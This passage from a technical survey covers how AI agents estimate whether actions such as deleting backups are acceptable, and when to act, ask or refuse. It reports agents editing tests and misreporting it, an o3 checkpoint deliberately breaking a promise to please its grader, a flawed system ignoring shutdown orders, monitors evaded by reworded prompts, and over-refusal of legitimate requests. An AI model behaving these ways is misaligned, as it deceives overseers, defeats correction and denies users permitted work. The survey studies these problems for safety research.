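and d is the difference in features between the two responses in each training comparison. Take a single feature, whether a response deletes backups, and set λ = 1. If no training comparison differed on this feature, u is 1. After 100 comparisons that did, it is 1/√101, or about 0.1. As with the lava, the model stays unsure about anything its training never tested. But H, in the simplified form that *RewardUQ* uses, contains only what people compared and not what they answered, so u falls just as fast if the raters were consistently wrong.

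### Mistakes that an ensemble shares

Write the score from member k of an ensemble as

rₖ = r* + b + eₖ,

where r* is the right score, b is an error common to all members, and eₖ is that member's own error. Averaging many members removes the eₖ but leaves b. The disagreement depends only on the eₖ, so it is the same whether b is 0 or 10. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for models trained against an ensemble. If the members have no common bias, the result approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n for n members. If they do, it converges just as surely on the biased goal.

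Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each response's score is a popular safeguard, but it can miss errors that reward models share. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses such a penalty to pick the best of several responses. With a penalty weight of 1, a response with a score of 5 and an uncertainty of 3 loses to one with a score of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5. But if raters liked quick clean-ups and never saw what the deleted folders contained, every reward model would learn to overrate deletion. The models would agree, so the penalty would be small.

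Members often share a lot. The ensemble in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) consists of ten reward models on one foundation, and nine of them branched off only after partial training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured what such shortcuts do to disagreement, using small language models that predict text one character at a time. If the members share a fraction s of their training, the loss of disagreement relative to fully independent models is roughly

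0.857 × s^0.445.

Sharing half of the training removed about 63% of the disagreement, and sharing 90% removed about 82%. Training only small add-on modules, which is a popular way to save money, reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four. The models tested were not reward models, but the result fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion well.

Even fully independent members can lack the same information, like the two judges who both say 0.5 because neither knows whether a second copy of the accounts exists. If half of all folders named "old" are junk and half hold the only copy of something, and no member looks inside, each will learn that deleting such a folder is acceptable half the time. Their disagreement is zero because they all average over the possible contents.

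Ravanbakhsh and colleagues express this as an equation. The part of a model's prediction error that better knowledge could remove is, on average,

avoidable error of one member = disagreement + avoidable error of the whole ensemble,

and only the first term on the right is visible from the members' outputs. The visible share seems to grow with size. Going by their fitted curves for Qwen models, a model ten times as large has about 24% less disagreement and about 47% less of the hidden error. The exact share depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle, which is uncertain.

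The agent can see from the entropy of the prediction that there is doubt about the folders named "old", but not whether more information could reduce it. Distributional reward models, which predict a mean and a variance for each score, have the same limitation. A large variance is a reason for care, but the agent can't tell from it whether opening the folder would help.

### When the true goal is missing

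All of these methods can go badly wrong if the principal's real goal is not among the possibilities the agent considers. Suppose the principal cares only about keeping financial records, but the agent considers only the two goals it started with, "any unused files may go" and "keep backups". It sees the principal delete three old backups of photos, and it gives each deletion a likelihood of 0.5 under the first goal and 0.1 under the second. The odds in favor of the first goal rise from 4:1 to 500:1. The agent does each step of the calculation correctly, but it now puts the chance that deleting the company accounts is unacceptable at about 0.05, when that deletion is certain to be unacceptable.

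*Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that its method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. The harm bound has the same requirement. When the prior excludes the truth, the posterior can still settle on the theories that best predict the observations, but the theory that best predicts which photos the principal deletes may be the worst guide to what the principal wants done with the accounts.

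Reserving some probability for "a goal I haven't thought of" is only a partial fix, because the agent must also estimate how likely each observation would be under that unknown goal. If the agent reserves 5% and gives each deletion a likelihood of 0.3 under the unknown goal, the three deletions shrink the reserve to 1.4%, even though the unknown goal is the true one. The designer could forbid the reserve from shrinking, but then the agent would never become confident about anything.

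*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how such errors affect deference in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In one of the paper's games, a system can take a safe action worth 1 to a person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which and can give orders. In 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the system values the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, and it ignores an order to shut down because it calculates that the order is a mistake. The error coincides with the −50 outcome in 5% of games, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5, more than the person can gain from all the other games.

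The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes the robot starts with correct beliefs about the person's goals. Carey argues this is a poor assumption for a shutdown button, which is meant to work when everything else has failed.

An agent can stop deferring without any programming error, because the value of waiting comes from uncertainty and shrinks as the agent learns. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent believes it has learned all it can about what people want, it learns nothing more from their objections. In the financial records example, the agent would still wait at a risk of 0.05 if the principal were perfectly rational and questions were free, but with the error-prone principal it would have stopped waiting once the risk fell to about 0.27, so it would delete the accounts without asking.

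Defenders of the approach can reply that an agent whose confidence is justified has little need to defer. This is partly right, though the off-switch paper adds that a person may know facts the robot doesn't, which is a reason to defer even when the goal is certain. The reply also assumes that the true goal was on the list. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues to test that assumption, in which the agent follows orders for a while and checks how well its model predicts them before it relies on its own judgement. This would catch some errors, but not the one about financial records if the orders during the trial period concerned only photos.

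Carey prefers designs in which less has to be correct. If the designers program the system to obey a shutdown order regardless of what it believes, only one small module has to be correct, rather than the whole account of human values, and the person in the game can expect a gain of 0.9. The gain disappears if a faulty system can find a way to avoid receiving the order. Rewarding the system for accepting shutdown doesn't fix this, since a large reward makes even a working system shut itself down, and a reward that exactly offsets its loss from shutdown leaves it ready to avoid the button for any trivial advantage.

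Other proposals seek deference without uncertainty about goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for agents with incomplete preferences, which would be neutral between running for a shorter or a longer time and so have no reason to resist being stopped. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee deference in a version of the partially observable game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also avoids inferring what people want, and addresses how to use a limited supply of human attention. These designs protect the principal's ability to stop an agent, but they don't estimate whether a deletion is acceptable, so an agent that obeys every order to stop can still delete the backups before anyone gives one.

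## Whether a model can judge its own conduct

An agent usually has more information about its next action than anyone checking it. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent searches the company's storage and finds a second copy of the backups. Its estimate that the deletion is unacceptable should fall from 0.24 to 0.20, while a judge that sees only the delete command has no reason to move from 0.24. Both numbers can be calibrated, because they rest on different information. The agent's developer is unsure about something else, which is how far to rely on the agent's report:

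P(deletion is unacceptable | the agent reports 0.20).

If the agent is calibrated, principals reject 20% of the deletions for which it reports a 0.20 probability of rejection. If they reject half of those deletions, the agent is not calibrated.

An agent's report can mislead the developer if the agent does not recognise that the deletion is unacceptable, recognises this but does not report it, or accurately predicts someone else's verdict instead of the principal's.

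### Reading harm from a model's activations

Some models seem to represent a request as harmful and comply anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by reading models' internal activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. The model has processed the full request at both points. But the researchers had noticed that models refused less often when the closing markers were missing, which suggested that something relevant to refusal happened between the two points.

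They first located two clusters of activations, one from harmful instructions that the model refused and one from harmless instructions that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to the refused harmful ones at the end of the instruction, but closer to the accepted harmless ones at the end of the prompt. The activations therefore seemed to reflect harmfulness at the first point and the decision to refuse at the second.

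The difference between two cluster centres gives a direction that researchers can add to a model's activations to steer it. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, which means they were nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the model whether a request such as making a cake could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

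The "No" about the cake is weak evidence of the model's judgement, because the refusal direction also produced "No" when the request was to make a bomb. Zhao and colleagues told a reader that this direction may simply elicit words of refusal. The "Certainly" is better evidence, but that result has held up only in part. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), steering towards harmfulness flipped 33% of replies from one Qwen model. It flipped 23% from a Llama model at first, but none in a stricter test that used a random direction as a control.

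Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard, which checks whether a new prompt's activations are closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasive jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. The signal also persisted after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests.

However, measuring accuracy only on harmful prompts favours whichever monitor flags more. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) made a fairer comparison on 15 models, using 2,248 prompts reworded so that harmful requests looked harmless or harmless ones looked alarming. Each monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about one in 20. The table gives medians across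 the models.

| Basis for flagging a prompt | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, end of prompt | 0.78 | 44% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

Activation monitors scored at least 0.998 on held-out prompts like those in their training data. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard in its original position ranked harm less accurately than a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class did better, at 0.81, but a standard text classifier trained on the same examples did about as well. The probes were clearly better only on requests that included a persuasive argument.

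Reading the activations at the end of the prompt caught the most harm, but this signal largely follows the model's own decision. To show this, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one of two models, A and B, refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the chance that A's score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one it answered, and π_BA the same for B. Their measure is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

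If both scores depended only on the prompt, every prompt that counted in favour of A's score would count against B's. For example, if π_AB were 0.7, π_BA would be 0.3 and Π would be zero. On a separate set of prompts, Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. A direct reading of the probability that the model would begin with a refusal gave 0.45.

A monitor that tracks whether the model will refuse can't catch a harmful request that the model shows no sign of refusing. Part of the monitor's apparent advantage came from counting refusals by keyword. The keyword method had counted 135 audited replies to harmful prompts as answers, but only 13 of them gave harmful help.

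### Why a harm signal is not yet a probability

Latent Guard's score is the prompt's average similarity to the harmful cluster minus its similarity to the harmless one. A score of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of harm. A developer could fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities, as in Platt scaling, but the curve would be reliable only for prompts like the ones used to fit it.

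Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are equally common and their scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the AUROC is 0.998, a score one standard deviation above the midpoint means a 98% chance of harm. If rewording the prompts moves the two bell curves together until the AUROC is 0.62, the same score means a 61% chance, but the developer's original calibration curve would still give 98%.

Like a guard model's probability, this one would also refer to the wrong event. These probes learn to recognise requests that people label harmful, not unacceptable actions by the model. A request to "free up some disk space" is harmless, even if the model does something unacceptable to fulfil it.

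### Models' forecasts of their own behaviour

A developer might ask an agent how often it would overstep. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 model configurations questions like this about behaviour such as lying under pressure, using nine sets of tests, and compared the answers with measured rates. Each correlation below shows how well predictions tracked which situations were riskier for a given model.

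| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The third and fourth rows also used the exact questions. The models had some idea of how AI systems behave but showed almost no special knowledge of themselves, and frontier models were no better at this. For harmful behaviour, models consistently gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general.

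### Violations that a model recognises but does not report

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small coding tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its code to satisfy the faulty test. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, while the other five models cheated in 467 of 600.

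Two AI judges then read the reasoning and final report from every attempt that involved cheating. The agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of these attempts, but explained it clearly in its report in only 30%. In 34%, it recognised the conflict but left it out of the report or misdescribed its code. Kimi K3 gave a clear explanation in 84% of its cases, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. Stated intentions were also a poor guide to behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated on 86% of its coding attempts.

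Some of the cheating may have come from uncertainty about which standard applied, since the instructions contained two conflicting ones. When Ozer and Nti added to the instructions that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

Developers can also train a model to report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

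On tests designed to provoke violations, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This is a share of all cases, and the share of violations that went unreported is

0.044 / (share of cases with a violation).

If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, it failed to report 22% of its violations, compared with about 9% if it broke them in half of cases.

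Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing honestly is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, hacking earns more reward. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but an honest confession can identify the hack, and it earns more if the judge can verify the hack more than half the time. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of set lengths, and its judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by labelling sentences with false word counts. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

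This argument works best when there is a definite violation. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a confession amounting to "this is fine" is as hard to check as the original output. If the agent reports that deleting the backups complied with its instructions, the judge still has to find out what the principal wanted, which was the original difficulty. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions are therefore least reliable when it is unclear whether an action is acceptable, which is when the agent most needs a good estimate.

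Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four habits it hadn't been trained to have. It confessed to each one on 17.5% to 20% of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. One of the habits was inventing citations, which an ordinary model may well do sometimes, so some of these confessions may have been true.

Several related methods train models to report on themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to admit mistakes. Questioning these models then revealed hidden objectives with an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained model, which lied under the same questioning. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an add-on to report honestly. The add-on is switched off while the main model works, so training it can't change the main model's conduct.

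Confessions come too late to prevent the backups from being deleted, but in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool while they misbehave. For GPT-4.1, the rate of successful, undetected misbehaviour fell from 56% to 6%. The agents reported less when a prompt relabelled the misbehaviour as routine compliance work, so an agent that already treats deleting old backups as routine would probably report nothing.

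### Calibration when the model knows it is being judged

These error rates all come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it knows it is being judged. Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that a system with enough awareness of its situation could feign helpfulness in tests and act adversarially once deployed. A developer who checks an agent's calibration in tests estimates

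P(unacceptable | the agent reports 0.05 and believes it is being tested),

but needs to know the same probability when the agent believes nobody is checking. If overseers reject five of every 100 such actions in tests, the agent looks perfectly calibrated at this level, even if they would reject 30 of every 100 in ordinary use. Running more tests makes the estimate of 5% more precise without bringing it any closer to 30%. The concern predates today's agents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raised the possibility that calibrated safety reports are fundamentally harder to get from a system that can plan to deceive its assessors.

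A reliable detector of deception would help, but researchers would need to test it on examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are lacking. A model that makes a false statement may be reacting to a trigger, playing a role, or repeating something the prompt has led it to believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured some nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. The monitor did not catch this, but the model could have either planned it or learned it as a reflex.

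Shah and colleagues caution that a model trained against its monitor could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

### Predicting the wrong party's verdict

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to do what its developer intends behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what models believe about the grader to tell the two apart.

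They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the first style, the tendency to side with the grader is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't),

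where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader more than users.

The opposing preferences are essential because, in early experiments where the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that other parties shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's style to please users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. They checked the method on three models trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

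Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more often with the grader over users and OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

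In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. In the documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership preferred that the model be honest, and the other preferred that it finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader preferred finishing | Broke it when the grader preferred honesty | Gap in log-odds |
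|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one run, the late version recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as failures but still planned to break its promise. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It recognised the violation but acted on what it expected the grader to reward. The same thing happened in a second test, which involved falsifying regulatory reports.

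Suppose the disk-cleaning agent learned from a grader that rewards free space and rarely checks what was in a deleted folder. The grader and the principals each judge 100 deletions.

| | Principal accepts | Principal rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | 75 | 22 |
| **Grader rejects** | 1 | 2 |

An agent that gives every deletion a 0.97 chance of acceptance has an ECE of 0 against the grader's verdicts. Its ECE is 0.21 against the verdicts of the principals, who accept only 76 of the 100 deletions. More training on the grader's verdicts wouldn't reduce this error, and a developer who checked calibration against the same grader wouldn't detect it. The developer would need the principals' own verdicts, and the most useful ones to collect are those on the 23 deletions where the principals and the grader disagree.

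The developer could ask the agent specifically how likely the principal would be to accept the deletion. But if the agent has learned to pursue the grader's approval, it may give whatever number it expects the grader to reward. Confession training has a similar weakness, because the reward model that scores confessions is also a grader, and it can reward honesty only to the extent that it can identify honest confessions.

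## Deciding whether to act, ask, refuse or escalate

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent estimates a 0.24 chance that deleting the backups is unacceptable, and the estimate is calibrated and honestly reported. The agent still has to choose between deleting them, asking, refusing and passing the decision to someone else. The right choice depends on the estimate and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

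### Chow's rule

The usual starting point is a rule that Chow published in 1957 for classifiers that may decline to answer. As Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and declining costs a fixed amount c. If the most likely answer has probability p_max, answering costs 1 − p_max on average, so the classifier should answer when

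p_max ≥ 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the classifier answers when the probability that its answer is correct is at least 0.8. For a yes-or-no question, it declines when the probability of "yes" is between 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only has to determine which side of a threshold the probability is on, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer.

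If a developer applies this rule to answer confidence, the agent deletes the backups, because it is 99% sure that its command is correct. Applying the rule to acceptability is better, because the agent is only 76% sure that the deletion is acceptable and narrowly declines. But the rule still treats all mistakes as equally bad, and destroying the company's accounts is much worse than leaving unneeded files on a disk.

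Let p be the chance that the deletion is unacceptable, B the benefit of an acceptable deletion, L the loss from an unacceptable one, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. The three options are worth

- acting: (1 − p)B − pL
- asking: (1 − p)B − c
- refusing: 0.

Asking avoids the loss because the agent deletes the folder only if the answer is yes. With B = 1, L = 50 and c = 0.2, acting is worth −11.24, asking 0.56 and refusing 0, so the agent should ask. Acting is better than asking only when p is below c/L = 0.004, and asking is better than refusing when p is below 1 − c/B = 0.8. If B and L are both 1, the thresholds become c and 1 − c, which is Chow's rule with asking in place of declining.

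*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. For the backups, most errors in p would do no harm, since a p of 0.1 and a p of 0.5 both mean the agent should ask. Errors are more serious when p is near 0.004. To show with 95% confidence that the true rejection rate is below 0.004, a developer would need about 750 verdicts with no rejections. Reducing the harm from mistakes will often be easier than proving that they are that rare.

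### When a question is a nuisance

Changing one or two numbers at a time changes the best option.

| Situation | Act | Ask | Refuse | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | −11.24 | 0.56 | 0 | Ask |
| The agent moves the folder to cheap storage instead, so a mistake costs only 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0 | Act |
| The agent has strong evidence that the folder is junk, so p is 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | Act |
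| The principal is asleep, and waiting costs 0.9 | −11.24 | −0.14 | 0 | Refuse |
| A written order says to keep backups, so p is 0.97 | −48.47 | −0.17 | 0 | Refuse |

The second row is the most useful for someone designing an agent. The agent is as unsure as in the first row, but asking is a nuisance because the principal can easily get the folder back. The fourth row has the same p as the first but a different answer, so no single threshold on p works everywhere. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) accordingly states Chow's rule with a separate penalty for declining each case.

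Asking is also less valuable if the answer is unreliable, as with the error-prone principal in the off-switch game. If the principal carelessly approves 5% of unacceptable deletions, asking adds an expected loss of 0.24 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.6. The value of asking then falls from 0.56 to −0.04, which is slightly worse than refusing. Since people approve most permission prompts, an agent should name the folder and say what is in it, so that the principal has a reason to check before approving.

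### Matching the response to the doubt

In the examples so far, one question to the principal has resolved all the uncertainty. But principals often know what they want without knowing what is on their disks. Suppose the principal can say whether they mind losing spare backups, but only a search can show whether a second copy exists.

| What the agent has learned | Chance that deletion is unacceptable | Value of deleting |
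|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | −11.24 |
| A second copy exists | 0.20 | −9.20 |
| The principal doesn't mind losing spares | 0.05 | −1.55 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

Neither asking nor searching is enough alone. An agent that only asks loses 0.2 and still shouldn't delete anything. If a search reduces the payoff by 0.01, searching first and asking only if there is a second copy has an expected value of −0.01 + 0.95 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.56.

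An agent should therefore work out what it is unsure about before choosing how to respond:

- If it lacks a fact, such as whether a second copy exists, it should look the fact up.
- If it doesn't know what the principal intends, it should ask the principal.
- If it doesn't know what is permitted, it should read the policy, or ask whoever maintains it.
- If people's interests conflict, for example because a colleague relies on files that the principal wants gone, it should pass the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

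*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention, makes a similar division for chatbots. It uses three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all three are 1. In all other cases, the designer chooses how to combine the scores, and the survey suggests a weighted average as one option.

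Averaging the scores would be a poor choice for the backups. If the request counts as fully answerable, the scores are 1, 0.99 and 0.76, which average 0.92, so near-certainty about the command would hide the doubt about the deletion. Even a better function would produce only a degree of abstention, and the agent also needs to know whether to search, ask or escalate. Wen and colleagues observe that most methods rely on the model's confidence, although answerability and fit with human values are hard to express as confidence.

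### Doubt that doesn't matter

An agent doesn't always need to resolve its uncertainty before acting. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this point. For each set of preferences s that fits what the model has been told, let A(s) be the set of acceptable actions. The model should act if some action belongs to every A(s), and ask if each A(s) contains something but no action belongs to all of them. If the requirements rule out every action, asking about preferences won't help, and the model should propose the permitted change to the requirements that gives up the least, which the paper calls relaxing.

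In one of their examples, four residents rank four apartments.

| Resident | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | A | B |
| 2 | D | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | D | A | C |

The group wants the apartment whose lowest ranking by any resident is as high as possible. That is A, which nobody ranks below third. If the model doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers A or C, it should still choose A, because that resident ranks A second or third either way. But if it doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers A or B, it has to ask, because if resident 1 prefers B, A drops to fourth on that resident's list and B becomes the best choice.

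Two more pairs of tasks use the same apartments. In the first pair, the model doesn't know the group's rule. If the group wants either the lowest total of ranks or the most first choices, D wins under both rules, so the model should act. If the worst-ranking rule is also possible, the model should ask. In the second pair, a rent limit of 10,000 and a commute limit of 18 minutes leave only C. Lowering the rent limit to 7,000 rules out every apartment, so the model should propose raising one of the limits.

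The researchers compared four models on 4,320 tasks of this sort about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching partners. Acting was the right choice in half of the tasks.

| Model | Correct decisions | Pairs with both decisions correct | Errors where acting was right | Errors where asking or relaxing was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
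| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 21.7% | 3.8% |

These models usually recognised when they had to intervene, but also intervened when they already had enough information to act. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, got 83.5% of decisions right if its unfinished responses count as errors.

Part of the problem was how the tasks asked for an answer. Only 51% of GPT-6 Astra's responses combined a correct decision with content that the automatic checker accepted. The model chose to relax in all 720 cases where that was right, but failed the check every time because it left out a field that the prompt hadn't clearly required. In a further comparison on 2,160 tasks, spelling out the required content raised its share of fully correct responses from 51% to 94%.

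When Li and colleagues also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, correct decisions rose from 92.6% to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, from 92.1% to 97.0% for Gemini and from 85.7% to 94.2% for Claude. Reminding models that they could intervene added little once the required content was clear. Offering four ready-made responses helped GPT-6 Astra and Gemini but nearly doubled Claude's unnecessary interventions. A developer could apply the evidence request by having an agent write down what it would do after each possible answer before it asks a question. If every answer leads to the same action, the agent can skip the question.

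The benchmark leaves out probabilities and losses. An agent that followed its rule strictly would ask about the backups even when the risk is only 0.002 and acting is worth more. One kind of error can also be much worse than the other. Gemini intervened unnecessarily in 11.3% of the tasks where it should have acted, and acted too soon in 5.5% of those where it shouldn't have. If an unnecessary question is a loss of 0.2 and a bad deletion is a loss of 50, the total loss from premature actions would be about 120 times that from unnecessary questions.

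### Agents that ask too little, or about the wrong things

When models have to notice that a request is missing information, they usually ask too little. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone, along with a history of 3,051 of the owner's past actions. If the request was to book the owner's usual restaurant for tomorrow, the agent could find the restaurant in the history but had to ask about the time and the number of guests. Claude Opus 5, the best agent, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but completed only 47.7% of tasks as the owner wanted.

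The agents obtained at most 44% of the details that only the owner could supply, and 23% to 40% of what they asked was unnecessary or repeated. Ning and colleagues found that the reasoning of one Qwen model often considered whether to ask, then justified guessing instead. With a separate stage for questions before the task, Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 85% of the necessary details, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. But the share of its requests that were useful fell from 60% to 43%.

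Agents ask badly chosen questions in other benchmarks too. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents asked 609 questions, of which only 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. Models also vary widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that on incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

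The gap between recognising doubt and acting on it is clearest in Su and Cardie (2026), *Knowing but Not Showing*. When they asked ten older models whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but many also called a large share of clear questions ambiguous, which makes the result less impressive. When the same models simply had to answer, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. This difference between the two tasks may explain why Li and colleagues found too many interventions while most studies find too few. The prompts Li and colleagues used made the models choose between acting and intervening, whereas an ordinary request just calls for an answer.

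Under the decision rule, an agent should become more careful as the possible loss grows. *AgentAbstain* suggests that this doesn't happen by default. It pairs 263 tasks that an agent should carry out with near-identical ones where it should refuse or ask. On average, the 17 models were right in 81% of the first group and 59% of the second. The prospect of a lasting effect made them no more cautious, since they held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only involved reading. Where the warning sign appeared during the task, agents had already seen it in 74% of the failures and carried on, so many failures weren't due to missing information.

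### Refusing harmless requests

The arithmetic above includes no loss from refusal, but a user with a legitimate request loses the benefit B. Such refusals are now fairly rare on everyday requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three open-weight models on 100,000 real chatbot prompts and gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3%, though some of those prompts may have warranted refusal.

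The rates are much higher for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test of this kind, but between 15% and 45% of those in the newer FalseReject. Sometimes a separate classifier blocks the request, rather than the model. On another set of difficult prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused 6.2%, so retraining the model to refuse less would leave almost three quarters of those refusals in place.

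*RefusalBench* (2026) measured how often models refuse requests about biological research. Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.6% to 94.9% across models, and three models refused more than half of the requests that the researchers had written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these and 51.9% of the borderline ones. A model that weighed the probability of harm against the benefit should refuse borderline requests more often than legitimate ones.

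### Choosing cases to label and cases to escalate

In training, developers can use the same estimates to choose which cases an overseer labels, a method called active learning. The useful cases are those where labels can reduce the uncertainty. High uncertainty alone doesn't identify them, because the overseer's verdict on a case that divides people evenly may reveal little about the next one.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) recommends looking for cases where plausible models disagree about which label is most likely. For several judges, one way to measure this is

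disagreement = average of the judges' highest probabilities − highest probability after averaging the judges.

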